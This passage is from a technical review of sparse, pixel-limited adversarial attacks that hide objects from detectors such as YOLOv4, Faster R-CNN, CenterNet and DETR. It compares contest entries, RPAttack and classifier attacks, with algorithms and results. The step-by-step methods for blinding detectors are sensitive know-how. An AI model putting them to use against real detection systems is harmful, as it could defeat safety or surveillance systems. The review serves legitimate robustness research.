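*Category-wise Attack* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that an attacker has to do more than flatten the peak. The attack changed the class at every detected point on the heatmap, but CenterNet still found the objects, and its mAP barely fell. A shorter version of the paper was published in 2021 as *Transferable Adversarial Examples for Anchor Free Object Detection*.

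They found two reasons. Sometimes a neighbouring cell became the new peak. Suppose CenterNet reports peaks above 0.30, and the dog has a peak of 0.70 beside a cell at 0.28. The attack flattens the peak but happens to raise its neighbour to 0.35, which CenterNet then reports as a dog. The new box lies 4 pixels from the old one, so their IoU is 0.96. In other cases, new peaks appeared further away. After an attack on the midpoint of a standing person, CenterNet reported two people, one centred on the upper body and one on the lower.

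The cells that can take over in this way are called "runner-up pixels" in the 2021 paper and "potential pixels" in the 2020 paper. Nearly all of them had scores just below the detection threshold. CenterNet's training probably helps to create them. The training target peaks at each object's centre and falls off smoothly around it, and the penalty for a high score in a cell with target $Y$ is multiplied by $(1-Y)^4$. Where the target is 0.8, this factor is 0.0016, so training does little to keep scores low right next to a centre.

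Liao and colleagues therefore attacked every heatmap cell above 0.1, including the runners-up. They call the method category-wise because it attacks all objects of a class together. The sparse version begins with the class that has the highest total score. It finds a change to the whole image that would make the detector mislabel the target cells, approximates the boundary between right and wrong labels as flat near the changed image, and searches for a way to cross that boundary by changing few pixels. It then drops the cells that have fallen below 0.1 and repeats. A dense version changes nearly every pixel slightly. The table gives the mAP of CenterNet with two backbones on COCO and on PascalVOC, another collection of photographs.

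| Backbone and images | Before attack | Sparse attack | Pixels changed (sparse) | Dense attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, COCO | 29% | 2.7% | 0.39% | 0.2% |
| DLA-34, COCO | 37% | 3.0% | 0.65% | 0.2% |
| ResNet-18, PascalVOC | 67% | 6% | 0.22% | 7% |
| DLA-34, PascalVOC | 77% | 11% | 0.27% | 5% |

The sparse attack took 216 seconds per image with DLA-34 on COCO, compared with 2.4 seconds for the dense one. The pixel shares are hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper's 18 examples of the sparse attack, which change between 2.0% and 11.7% of the image. Either the examples are unrepresentative or the two sets of figures measure different things. Small objects were easier to attack than large ones, perhaps because a large object has more high-scoring cells to suppress.

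The perturbations also affected detectors that do not use a heatmap. Liao and colleagues saved the altered PascalVOC images as JPEG files, which loses some detail, and tested them again. The sparse attack built on DLA-34 now reduced that detector's mAP only to 41%. On the same images, Faster R-CNN's mAP fell from 71% to 44%, and that of SSD300, a one-stage detector, from 77% to 62%.

These results support Bao's argument less than they seem to. The attack targets cells in the heatmap, but it can change pixels anywhere in the image. The experiments therefore show that CenterNet fails when its central peaks and their runners-up disappear, not that an attacker should change pixels at the object's centre. They also measure mAP, which an attack can lower by changing predicted labels without hiding any objects.

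### Why Faster R-CNN depends less on the centre

The first stage of Faster R-CNN favours the centre only indirectly. In training, according to Zhou and colleagues, an anchor box counts as an object if its IoU with a real object's box exceeds 0.7, and as background if it is below 0.3. An anchor of the dog's size can be up to 35 pixels to one side and still count as an object. In this sense, Bao is right that the centre relates to IoU. But many anchors around the centre qualify, and no single cell is responsible for the dog.

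The second stage depends even less on the object's centre. It divides the features inside each proposed region into a fixed grid, usually 7 × 7, summarises each part, and passes all 49 summaries to the classifier. A thin cross that spans the dog's box passes through only the 13 parts in the middle row and column. The other 36 contain no changed pixels, although nearby changes can still affect them through their receptive fields. The classifier may still recognise the dog from its head and paws. The detector also classifies other regions separately, such as one around the head alone, and their centres lie elsewhere.

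Wu and colleagues give this pooling as one reason two-stage detectors resist local changes. They also say that all features in a region contribute equally, which is too strong because the classifier can learn to give some parts more weight than others. But the design does not give the centre a special role.

Their other reason, that Faster R-CNN's features have a stride of 4 and YOLOv4's a stride of 32, is less convincing. CenterNet also has a stride of 4, and it depends on the centre more than any other detector here. Faster R-CNN also doesn't always use a stride of 4. Bao's version has a feature pyramid, which is a stack of feature maps at several resolutions. It uses the fine maps for small objects and the coarse maps for large ones. *LipSSD* (2026) describes the same arrangement in FCOS, with strides from 8 to 128. The dog is 320 pixels wide after the contest's resizing, so the usual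 rule for Faster R-CNN would assign it to the map with a stride of 16.

A feature map with a small stride can still have a large receptive field. *Leveraging Self-Supervised Instance Contrastive Learning for Radar Object Detection* (2024) uses a pyramid with strides of 4, 8 and 16. Top-down connections feed the coarse maps into the finer ones, so features on the fine map also carry information from a wide area. The stride explanation works best for small objects on YOLOv4's coarsest grid, but YOLOv4 handles many small objects on its finer grids.

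In Wu and colleagues' tests, a single cross on each object centre removed every box in 75% of images on YOLOv4 but in only 15.3% on Faster R-CNN. It left 18.6% of the boxes on YOLOv4 and 39.5% on Faster R-CNN. With two lines in each direction, the share of images cleared on Faster R-CNN rose to 61.5%. The pooling explanation predicts this rise, because more lines reach more parts of each region. But the second pattern also changed twice as many pixels, and Faster R-CNN had the lower confidence threshold. The results therefore don't establish that pooling is why Faster R-CNN is harder to blind with a centred cross.

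### Newer YOLO versions and transformers

Before Bao's paper, designers had begun to move away from making a single cell responsible for each object. *SID* (2020) contrasts the first YOLO, which predicted boxes only near object centres and so missed many objects, with FCOS, which uses all the points inside a box.

*TOOD* (2021) went further and let the network's own predictions decide which locations to train. For each location, it computes

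$$t=s^{\alpha}\,u^{\beta}$$

where $s$ is the score for the correct class, $u$ is the IoU between the predicted box and the real one, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each counts. The locations with the highest $t$ become the positive examples for the object. YOLOv8 and several later versions use this task-aligned assignment.

With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=6$, suppose a location on the dog's chest has a class score of 0.80 and an IoU of 0.70, and one near its head has 0.90 and 0.85. Their values of $t$ are 0.09 and 0.34, so training favours the head. The centre is no longer guaranteed to be favoured, though it may often be, since, as *FCOS* (2020) argues, locations near the centre make more reliable predictions. Effective receptive fields also still matter wherever a detector uses convolutional layers. The centre probably remains important on average in these detectors, but an attacker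 can't assume it is the most important place on a particular object.

Some newer detectors also do without NMS, so that part of Bao's argument does not apply to them. *End-to-End Object Detection with Fully Convolutional Network* (2020) trained a convolutional detector to output one box per object. In a comparison of several training rules, leaving out NMS lowered mAP by at most 0.4 points. YOLOv10 (2024) also works without NMS.

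Transformer detectors such as DETR have neither a responsible cell nor NMS. Each output slot starts from a learned query, a list of numbers that the network uses to gather information from anywhere in the image. DETR describes each box by its centre, width and height, but it can work out the centre from the dog's outline without relying on the pixels at the centre. Some later versions attach a reference point to each query, which brings back a preference for certain locations.

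The centre no longer has a reserved role in the design of these detectors, but a patch there can still hide a person from a recent YOLO model. In Liang and colleagues' tests, described earlier, a square patch at the centre of a person usually left YOLO11s, which uses task-aligned assignment, with no box at all. The patch seldom had that effect on Grounding DINO-Tiny, a transformer detector descended from DETR. The tests always placed the patch at the centre, so they don't show whether its position mattered.

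## Crosses, stars and grids drawn around the centre

Bao fixed the shape and position of each cross in advance and optimised only its colours. This avoids the hardest part of a pixel-limited attack, which is deciding which pixels to change. It also makes the choice of shape important, because the colours cannot fully make up for badly placed lines.

### Why a pixel count is hard to optimise

Under the contest's budget, an attacker can pick any 5,000 of the 250,000 pixels in an image. The number of possible selections has more than 10,600 digits. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021), which tries to fool detectors with small patches, considers trying every possible mask shape over the whole image, but describes this as a discrete search in too many dimensions to be practical. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues note that choosing pixels under an $L_0$ limit is NP-hard in general, which means no known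 algorithm solves every case efficiently.

The number of changed pixels also doesn't fall when a small gradient step shrinks a pixel's change without removing it. Averaging two perturbations that are within the pixel limit can produce one that exceeds it. If each changes 5,000 pixels, with none in common, the average changes 10,000.

The gradient is also a poor guide to which pixels to pick, because it describes the effect of small changes and a sparse attack makes large ones. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compared the predicted and actual effects of changing a pixel in image classifiers. On five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, the correlation was between −0.21 and 0.04. On two of them, changing the pixels with the best predicted effect made the attack slightly worse on average.

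The gradient was somewhat more useful for choosing the colour of a given pixel. Setting each of the three colour channels to its minimum or maximum gives eight possible colours. The colour selected using the gradient was the best of the eight in 15–23% of cases on ImageNet, compared with 12.5% by chance. With a fixed mask, the gradient is needed only for this easier task, although these tests did not include detectors.

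### A fixed mask with learned colours

In Bao's mask equation, given earlier as $x'=x\odot(1-M)+P\odot M$, the mask $M$ stays fixed and the attack learns the colours $P$. If $L$ is the loss, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial P}=M\odot\frac{\partial L}{\partial x'}$$

This gradient is zero outside the mask. A mask with 1,041 open pixels leaves 3,123 colour values to learn, three per pixel, an ordinary problem for gradient methods.

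However, an attack with a fixed pattern cannot correct a badly placed mask. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues describe such a pattern as an extreme prior, which puts all its probability on one mask before the attack starts. In their tests on pictures of people, Faster R-CNN still detected 28.3% of the people under a fixed grid, but only 8.8% under PGD$_0$, an attack that reselects its pixels at every step. On YOLOv3 both figures were below 1%, so choosing better pixels could hardly improve the attack. But PGD$_0$ scatters its pixels over the image, which would usually break the contest's limit of ten regions.

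Learning the mask has since become more practical, at least for classifiers. *Fast LapSum* (Antczak, Książek and colleagues, 2026) gives every pixel a score and changes exactly the $K$ pixels with the highest scores. This selection changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient, so the gradient step uses a smooth version in which each pixel is partly selected and the fractions add up to $K$. With 100 changed pixels, the attack fooled the classifier ResNet-50 on 92.6% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, compared with 66.3% for an older method, Sparse-PGD. Neither method has to join its pixels into a few regions.

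### How thick to draw the cross

Bao places the crossing point of the two lines at the object centre and varies their thickness with the number of objects detected. The pixel budget makes some such adjustment necessary. Take an object with a box 200 pixels wide and 150 high, and a cross that spans the box with lines $t$ pixels thick. The lines share a $t \times t$ square in the middle, so the cross uses

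$$200t+150t-t^2$$

pixels. With $t=3$, this is 1,041 pixels, or 0.42% of a 500 × 500 image, and four such crosses fit in the budget. With lines 2 pixels thick, seven fit. With lines 1 pixel thick, fourteen would fit, but the region rule allows only ten unless some of them touch.

Thinner lines also raise the contest score if they still hide the object. If this object were the only one in its image, hiding it would score 1.79 with 3-pixel lines and 1.93 with 1-pixel lines.

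Bao also argues that thin lines have a stronger effect because they affect "a wider range of image feature". Bao reports that experiments confirmed this, but gives no results for different thicknesses. The argument works if the attacker uses the saved pixels to make the lines longer or add more of them. At the same length, a thinner cross passes through the same parts of the image but changes fewer pixels in each, so it should be weaker.

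The crosses used much less than the full budget. Their published score on YOLOv4 was 1,610 over 1,000 images, or 1.61 per image. An image can score at most 2 minus the fraction of the budget used, so the attack used at most 39% of the budget on average, or 0.78% of the pixels.

### Why long thin shapes reach more of the detector

The 3-pixel cross in this example changes about as many pixels as a solid 32 × 32 square. After YOLOv4 enlarges the image to 608 × 608 pixels, the two shapes compare as follows on its coarsest grid:

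| | Cross | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed in the original | 1,041 | 1,024 |
| Size after enlargement | Lines 243 and 182 pixels long, 3.6 thick | 39 × 39 pixels |
| Grid cells it meets | 13 to 15 | 4 to 9 |

The horizontal line crosses 8 or 9 columns and the vertical line 6 or 7 rows, depending on where the object lies relative to the grid. The two lines share one cell. The cross meets a few more cells if one of its lines runs along a border between cells.

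Changing pixels in more cells helps the attack because a neighbouring cell may still detect the object after the central one is suppressed. The cross changes pixels in roughly a quarter of the cells that the object's box touches.

But the cross covers only about 11% of the area of the cells it meets, while the square covers between 16% and 37%. The $L_0$ limit favours thin lines like these because the attacker can give each changed pixel any colour. A cap on the size of each change would probably make them much less effective.

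Faster R-CNN's second stage divides each region into 49 parts, so patches can also be compared by how many parts they touch. When the region matches the object's box, the cross touches 13 parts and the square touches 9. A grid with two lines each way, each half as thick as the lines of the cross, uses the same number of pixels and touches 24. By this measure, a plain cross has only a small advantage over a square, and a grid has a much larger one.

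Zhang and colleagues, who placed seventeenth, reviewed other leading entries and also concluded that lines had more effect than blocks and used fewer pixels. They conjectured that a block influences only a small part of a convolutional layer's output, while a line crosses a wider area, but said this still needed testing.

### DPAttack's stars and grids

Wu and colleagues used the same mask equation as Bao and also centred their shapes on the detected boxes. A 1 × 1 grid is a plain cross, with one horizontal and one vertical line, and a 2 × 2 grid has two of each. They call the star "asteroid-shaped" in their paper, but the option in their published code is "astroid", the name of a four-pointed curve whose sides bend inwards. They probably drew the star with thin lines, because shrinking it to 80% of its width reduced the pixels changed on YOLOv4 by about 22%, close to the 20% expected for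 lines and well below the 36% expected for a solid star.

They took the boxes from each detector's own output, so the same shape changes a different number of pixels for each detector. "Cleared" means no boxes remained in the image, and the last row uses the highest-scoring shape for each image.

| Shape | YOLOv4: cleared | Boxes left | Pixels changed | Score | Faster R-CNN: cleared | Boxes left | Pixels changed | Score |
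|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star, 80% size | 96.2% | 2.76% | 0.89% | 1,515 | 65.4% | 12.3% | 1.05% | 1,241 |
| Star, full size | 100% | 0% | 1.14% | 1,401 | 78.8% | 7.6% | 1.27% | 1,203 |
| 1 × 1 grid | 75% | 18.62% | 0.45% | 1,423 | 15.3% | 39.5% | 0.55% | 906 |
| 2 × 2 grid | 100% | 0% | 0.87% | 1,457 | 61.5% | 15.38% | 1.10% | 1,160 |
| 3 × 3 grid | 100% | 0% | 1.29% | 1,305 | 86.5% | 8.6% | 1.47% | 1,076 |
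| 4 × 4 grid | 100% | 0% | 1.54% | 1,158 | 84.6% | 9.38% | 1.63% | 1,017 |
| Best per image | 98.3% | 1.82% | 0.87% | 1,563 | 76.5% | 12.1% | 0.98% | 1,436 |

On YOLOv4, two lines each way were enough to clear every image, and further lines only wasted pixels.

The Faster R-CNN results depend more on the number of pixels than on the shape. The smaller star and the 2 × 2 grid changed nearly the same share of pixels and cleared nearly the same share of images. The full-size star changed more pixels and cleared more images than either, and the 3 × 3 grid exceeded the full-size star on both measures. The table therefore gives little reason to prefer stars to grids.

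Small differences in the table may be chance. Judging by their values, the success rates for single shapes seem to come from only 52 images. If so, the smaller star succeeded on 34 images against Faster R-CNN and the 2 × 2 grid on 32, while the 3 × 3 grid beat the 4 × 4 grid by one image. The gap between the cross, which succeeded on 8 images, and the 2 × 2 grid is too large to attribute to chance.

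Choosing the best shape for each image, rather than using the best single shape for all of them, raised the score by 195 points on Faster R-CNN but by only 48 on YOLOv4. Different images may need different shapes on Faster R-CNN, though trying several shapes per image could also explain some of the gain.

Bao's crosses scored 1,610 on YOLOv4 and 1,174 on Faster R-CNN, while the plain cross in the table scored 1,423 and 906, so something other than shape also mattered. Bao's result is more impressive because one set of crosses had to work on both detectors. The thickness of the lines, the loss functions or the way the attack updated the colours could explain the gap.

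Two other teams also used grids. Zhao and colleagues started with solid squares, but a 70 × 70 square uses 4,900 pixels, almost the whole budget. They multiplied the mask by a grid pattern to remove some of the pixels, which let them cover larger areas. Adding these thinned patches to the options for each image raised the combined score on the two white-box detectors from 1,507 to 2,400, and adding patches of several sizes raised it to 3,071. Huang and colleagues found that grid-shaped patches needed the fewest changed pixels to succeed in their experiments, so they drew grid lines inside small areas selected with gradients. They published no figures comparing the shapes.

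### Squares against grids with the same number of pixels

Bao objects to square patches but never tests a cross against one. The paper shows some other sparse shapes and reports good results "in some cases", without giving numbers. DPAttack's table doesn't include a square patch either.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues made the missing comparison in 2023, using a grid instead of a cross. They attacked one person in each of 1,000 COCO images, gave every shape the same number of pixels and optimised the colours each time. They limited the pixels to 5% of the object's area. For an object filling a 200 × 150 box, that would be 1,500 pixels, enough for a square 39 pixels wide or a 2 × 2 grid with lines about 2 pixels thick. The table shows the percentage of people that each detector still found.

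| Detector | No attack | One square | Four squares | Small grid | 2 × 2 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD512 | 95.6 | 6.2 | 22.8 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| YOLOv3 | 92.1 | 11.5 | 17.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| YOLOX | 99.4 | 25.2 | 43.3 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 98.3 | 85.0 | 76.4 | 46.9 | 28.3 |
| Mask R-CNN | 98.9 | 88.7 | 77.7 | 53.3 | 32.9 |
| Mask R-CNN with Swin | 99.6 | 81.7 | 79.5 | 51.5 | 41.0 |
| DETR | 99.6 | 94.5 | 90.4 | 85.7 | 75.3 |
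| DAB-DETR | 98.5 | 74.7 | 67.1 | 28.1 | 18.5 |
| Deformable DETR | 97.3 | 67.1 | 46.2 | 20.0 | 7.8 |

The first three detectors are one-stage, the next three are two-stage, and the last three are transformer detectors. Swin is a transformer that replaces the usual convolutional backbone of Mask R-CNN.

The 2 × 2 grid beat the single square on all nine detectors, and did so again on other kinds of object and on two collections of street scenes, where the limit was 10% of the object's area. These results are much better evidence for thin lines than the contest provides. The advantage was especially large on Faster R-CNN, which still found 85.0% of people under the square but only 28.3% under the grid. On YOLOv3, where the square already hid most people, the grid reduced the share detected from 11.5% to 0.2%.

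Spreading the pixels out did not always help. Four separate squares hid fewer people than one square on all three one-stage detectors, but more on the other six detectors. This may be because one-stage detectors depend more on the object centre, which a single large patch disrupts more thoroughly. But the pattern was less clear for other kinds of object, where four squares did slightly better than one on YOLOv3, a one-stage detector.

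Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that large receptive fields make a detector more robust, because each feature can use more of the surrounding image, whereas Wu and colleagues' explanation is that small receptive fields help Faster R-CNN resist sparse patches. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues point to DETR, which has attention covering the whole image and resisted every shape in the table better than the other detectors did. The detectors also differ in training and in how they produce boxes, so neither team's results isolate the effect of the receptive field.

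A 2 × 2 grid that spans a person's bounding box also crosses the person's outline in several places, while a compact square may lie entirely inside the outline. In the same tests, masks that followed the outline did better than the grid on most detectors, so part of the grid's advantage may come from reaching the outline rather than from spreading its pixels over a wider area.

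## Choosing the pixels from gradients

Bao put every cross in the middle of a box because of an assumption about object centres. Three other contest teams, and a later attack called RPAttack, instead tried to measure which pixels matter in each image. They used the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For pixel $i$ this is

$$g_i=\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}$$

which consists of three numbers, one per colour channel. If they are large in absolute terms, a slight change of colour at that pixel changes the loss a lot. One backward pass through the detector gives the gradient for all 250,000 pixels of a contest image. Researchers call a map of these values a saliency map.

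An attack cannot always use the strongest pixels in a saliency map, because they may be scattered over the image and the contest allowed only ten regions. The map is also computed from the unaltered image, so it goes out of date once the attack has coloured some pixels. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues point out that a sparse attack has to choose its pixels and their colours together, and that an early method for doing so, by Carlini and Wagner, needs many rounds of attack. The algorithms below differ mainly in how they group the pixels and how often they recompute the gradients.

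### Joining the strongest pixels with lines

The winning entry, by Liu and colleagues, takes an image, the two white-box detectors and a number $k$. It works in rounds:

1. Run both detectors on the current image, compute a joint loss from the confidence of the boxes, and find its gradient at every pixel.
2. Select the $k$ pixels with the largest gradients. The team set $k$ to 10, 20 or 35, depending on the image's score on the white-box detectors.
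3. Join the selected pixels with lines.
4. Change the pixels in the direction that lowers the boxes' confidence.
5. Start the next round from the altered image. Stop after a set number of rounds, such as ten, or when the contest score no longer rises.

The output is the highest-scoring version of the image. The team calls each new round a warm restart, because it continues from the last result instead of the clean image.

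The attack restarts because it affects objects at different times. In the picture of the dog and the bicycle, the ten largest gradients might all lie on the dog at first, and an attack that chose its pixels only once would put all of them there. After a round or two, the detector's confidence in the dog has fallen, and the largest gradients may lie on the bicycle.

To join the pixels, the algorithm picks one at random, draws a line to its nearest neighbour, sets the first pixel aside and repeats the process with the rest. This connects all $k$ pixels with $k-1$ lines, but not always the shortest ones. If P and Q are 30 pixels apart, Q and R 40, and P and R 60, starting from P or R gives lines totalling 70 pixels. Starting from Q gives 90, because the algorithm links Q to P, sets Q aside and then has to link P to R. The algorithm also leaves out any line longer than a set length, so an image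 can end up with several regions.

The lines contain most of the changed pixels. Connecting ten selected pixels spaced 50 apart would take nine lines with 49 new pixels each, so only 10 of the 451 changed pixels would be selected using gradients. The winning attack therefore has more in common with Bao's crosses than its description suggests, because it consists mostly of thin lines, although the gradients determine where those lines start and end.

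The attack scored just over 2,500 when built on YOLOv4 alone, just over 2,600 when built on Faster R-CNN alone, and just over 3,560 when built on both. Some tuning for the hidden detectors raised the last score to 3,761. Every version used both the restarts and the lines, so the results don't show how much either contributed, or whether lines between random points on the objects would have worked nearly as well.

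### Smoothing the gradients into compact areas

Gradients can vary sharply between neighbouring pixels. HNM-PGD, the entry by Zhang and colleagues, reduces this noise by averaging the gradient over $n$ copies of the image with different random noise $\eta_j$ added:

$$S_x=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(f(x+\eta_j))$$

Here $f$ is the detector. The algorithm then turns the smoothed map into a mask:

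1. Keep every pixel whose value exceeds the map's mean plus $\varphi$ standard deviations.
2. Look at a square window around each pixel. If the mask contains at least half of the pixel's neighbours, keep the pixel or add it to the mask. Otherwise leave it out. Repeat with smaller windows, with a 3 × 3 pass after each.
3. If the mask has too many pixels or more than ten regions, raise $\varphi$ by 0.1 and try again.
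4. Colour the pixels inside the finished mask by repeated gradient steps.

If the values followed a bell curve, $\varphi=2$ would keep 2.3% of the pixels in the first step, slightly over the budget, and $\varphi=2.1$ would keep 1.8%.

The half-neighbour rule removes isolated pixels and closes small gaps, which reduces the number of regions. The 3 × 3 pass also removes thin lines, because a pixel in the middle of a one-pixel-wide line has only two of its eight neighbours in the mask. In a solid block, only the corner pixels have too few neighbours. The rule therefore tends to keep compact areas, which in the team's examples fell on a horse's eye, a skateboard and a person's body.

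In a test on 100 images, the attack scored about 53 on YOLOv4, or 0.53 per image, compared with 1.61 for Bao's crosses on the full contest set. This gap probably overstates how much weaker the attack is, because the test used only 40 colouring steps. For their contest entry, the team used 800 smaller steps and kept the best result from several pixel limits, but still finished seventeenth. After reviewing other leading entries, they concluded that a patch's location mattered less than its shape.

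Object Hider, by Zhao and colleagues, offers two ways to choose locations. One computes a heatmap from the detector's intermediate layers. For a box $b$ with confidence $y_b$, the heatmap is

$$h_b=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \frac{\partial y_b}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k\Big)$$

where $A^k$ is the $k$-th channel of a layer's feature map. Multiplying a feature by its gradient estimates how much the feature contributes to the box's confidence. The method adapts Grad-CAM, a tool for explaining the decisions of image classifiers, which usually have to name only one object per picture.

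When an image contains several objects, the algorithm combines their heatmaps. It subtracts each heatmap's mean, divides by its standard deviation and multiplies by the square root of the box's area. The area factor keeps small boxes from having too much influence. For example, a 200 × 150 box gets a weight of 173 and a 50 × 50 box a weight of 50. The algorithm then adds up the heatmaps over all boxes and several layers, blurs the result and places patches on the hottest areas.

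### A vote among detectors

Zhao and colleagues saw a weakness in their own heatmap. The algorithm computes it before the attack begins, but the sensitive places can move during the attack. Their other method therefore chooses locations by running a short trial attack:

1. Attack each detector separately. The trial may change any pixel, but the loss includes a penalty on the sum of the squared changes, so large changes should occur only where they help most.
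2. Reduce each detector's perturbation to its $n$ strongest squares of a given size, and rescale the values, because perturbations for different detectors differ in strength.
3. Add up the values for all detectors and keep the $n$ squares with the highest totals.
4. Discard the trial colours and attack the detectors together, changing only those squares.

The vote included the two white-box detectors and EfficientDet, which the contest had not supplied. Suppose the rescaled values are 0.6 for square A and 0.4 for B on YOLOv4, 0.6 for C and 0.4 for B on Faster R-CNN, and 0.7 for D and 0.3 for B on EfficientDet. Square B has the highest total, 1.1, although it is not the strongest square on any detector. The aim is to find places that matter to several detectors, including ones outside the vote.

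Faster R-CNN's trial perturbations were spread too widely to combine with the others. The team gave 90% of the weight in its loss to boxes already in the clean image and 10% to boxes that appeared during the attack. This concentrated the changes on the main objects. Even a five-step trial attack gave a reasonable vote.

The table shows the combined score on the two white-box detectors, out of a possible 4,000.

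| Patches | Heatmap | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Basic squares | 1,390 | 1,507 |
| Best of several grid densities | 1,936 | 2,400 |
| Best of several densities and sizes | 2,713 | 3,071 |

The vote beat the heatmap every time, by 117 to 464 points. But thinning the patches into grids and trying several sizes roughly doubled the score with either method, so the shape of the patches and the chance to pick the best of several attempts mattered more here than how the team chose the locations.

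### RPAttack: adding and pruning patches

Huang and colleagues designed RPAttack around the problem that the important pixels are hard to identify at the start and change as the attack proceeds. RPAttack therefore keeps revising its choice. It takes an image and the two white-box detectors, and begins with a trial attack of its own:

1. Attack both detectors, changing any pixel inside the detected boxes, until neither detects anything. Add up the absolute gradients from all the steps.
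2. Divide each detected box into square cells of $m \times m$ pixels and total the accumulated gradients in each cell.
3. Select the five cells with the highest totals across all boxes.
4. Replace each solid cell with a grid of thin lines. The pixels on these lines form the starting mask.

If $x^{(t)}$ is the image at step $t$ of the trial attack, the total for a cell $c$ is

$$G(c)=\sum_t\sum_{i\in c}\left|\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(t)}}\right|$$

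where $J$ is the loss. Adding up many steps makes the map more stable than a single gradient. It also gives weight to objects that respond late, which Liu and colleagues handle with restarts.

The patches in the experiments measured 70 × 70 pixels. A 200 × 150 box divides into nine cells of that size, with the last row and column extending past its edges. A solid cell would use nearly all the pixels the contest allowed, so RPAttack needed the grid pattern to use five cells.

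The main attack restores the original image and colours only the pixels in the mask. In every iteration, each of these pixels moves a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of its gradient, with weights that balance the two detectors. The mask changes in two ways:

- Adding: while any object remains detected, RPAttack adds a new patch every 100 iterations, choosing the place from the current gradients. It stops adding when it reaches the maximum number of patches.
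- Pruning: RPAttack records the lowest number of boxes reached so far. Once the number has equalled this minimum 25 times, it considers the attack stable and starts restoring pixels that have changed by less than a third of the average.

The attack ends after 2,000 iterations, or 4,000 on the contest images, and outputs an altered image. An optional last step, called points-removal, restores any further pixels that do not affect the final detections.

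The pruning threshold can rise as pixels disappear. Suppose 500 pixels have changed by 150 brightness levels, 300 by 35 and 200 by 20. The average change is 89.5 and the threshold is a third of that, about 30, so the first round removes the 200 pixels that changed by 20. The average of the remaining pixels is 107, which raises the threshold to about 36, so the next round removes the 300 pixels that changed by 35. In practice the colours also change between rounds.

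Huang and colleagues prune during the attack, when the remaining pixels can still change to compensate, because removing pixels afterwards can make the detector find objects again. In the published pseudocode, RPAttack prunes only in iterations where the number of detected boxes is the lowest so far, so pruning pauses if an object reappears. Pruning can also begin while the detector still finds some objects. If the attack is stuck at two boxes, for example, it can remove weak pixels from old patches while adding new ones elsewhere.

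A pixel that has changed little may still be important. Pixels in a newly added patch have had fewer iterations in which to change, so the rule could remove them too early. The experiments don't test other pruning rules.

A similar ranking can also help train detectors that are harder to attack. During training, *PBCAT* (2025) divides a randomly placed patch into smaller parts and changes only the half with the largest average gradients, so training concentrates on the places where the detector is weakest.

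### How RPAttack compares with the contest entries

On the PascalVOC 2007 test images, RPAttack hid every object from both YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN while changing 0.45% of the pixels on average. Points-removal lowered the average to 0.32%, or about 800 pixels in a 500 × 500 image. These tests did not limit the number of regions.

A smaller test on PascalVOC images of sheep shows what adding and pruning contributed. All four attacks in the table chose their starting pixels from gradients.

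| Limit of ten regions | Adding and pruning | Hidden from YOLOv4 | Hidden from Faster R-CNN | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 98.9% | 95.0% | 2.00% |
| Yes | Yes | 99.6% | 98.3% | 0.62% |
| No | No | 94.3% | 89.2% | 2.00% |
| No | Yes | 100% | 100% | 0.33% |

Adding and pruning pixels cut the number changed by more than two thirds and hid more objects. Without this step, the attack did worse when it could use any number of regions. This fits the team's view that early gradients do not identify the right pixels. The same experiment compared gradient-based starting places with random ones and box centres.

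Huang and colleagues then ran RPAttack on the contest images. The table gives the average score per image, with a maximum of just under 2 for each detector.

| Attack | YOLOv4 | Faster R-CNN | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object Hider, up to ten regions | not given | not given | 2.760 |
| DPAttack, up to ten regions | 1.563 | 1.436 | 2.999 |
| RPAttack, up to ten regions | 1.615 | 1.512 | 3.127 |
| The same with points-removal | 1.627 | 1.522 | 3.149 |
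| RPAttack, no limit on regions | 1.723 | 1.721 | 3.444 |
| The same with points-removal | 1.789 | 1.784 | 3.573 |

Under the ten-region rule, RPAttack beat DPAttack's stars and grids by 0.150, or 5%. RPAttack's lead over Object Hider is less certain. Object Hider scores 2.760 in the table, but Zhao and colleagues report 3,071 points over 1,000 images, or 3.071 per image. By that score, Object Hider beat DPAttack and came within 0.078 of RPAttack. The possible mismatch between versions of Faster R-CNN, mentioned earlier, could also explain differences this small.

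The table also leaves out the winning entry, whose published scores do not separate the white-box detectors from the hidden ones. The table therefore doesn't show that RPAttack's way of choosing pixels is better than joining the strongest pixels with lines.

Without the region rule, RPAttack hid 99.9% of objects from YOLOv4 and 99.6% from Faster R-CNN while changing 0.42% of the pixels. Gradients may be most useful when an attacker can place many small patches. But DPAttack might also have improved without the rule, because it could have marked every object in a crowded image, and Huang and colleagues did not test this.

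### What research on classifiers found about gradients

Since these attacks appeared, researchers have studied pixel selection much more closely in image classifiers. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) describes sparse-AutoAttack, a test of how well a classifier withstands changes to a limited number of pixels. The test runs three attacks in turn and counts the classifier as fooled if any succeeds.

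Two of the three methods are versions of Sparse-PGD, which chooses pixels with gradients. It gives every pixel a score, changes the pixels with the highest scores, and uses gradients to update both scores and colours. If the selection stays the same for three iterations without success, it draws new random scores. One version updates the colours of the selected pixels only. The other also updates unselected pixels, so they already have useful colours if they are selected later.

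The third attack, Sparse-RS, uses no gradients at all. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, start with random pixels and give each one an extreme colour, with every channel at its minimum or maximum. The attack then repeats three steps:

1. Swap some of the changed pixels for others chosen at random, and give the new ones random extreme colours.
2. Run the classifier on the new image.
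3. Keep the swap if the loss has improved, and otherwise undo it.

Sparse-RS swaps fewer pixels at a time as the search goes on. By changing 50 pixels, about 0.1% of the image, it made the ResNet-50 classifier misclassify 95.8% of ImageNet photographs. PGD$_0$, which has access to gradients, reached 81.2%.

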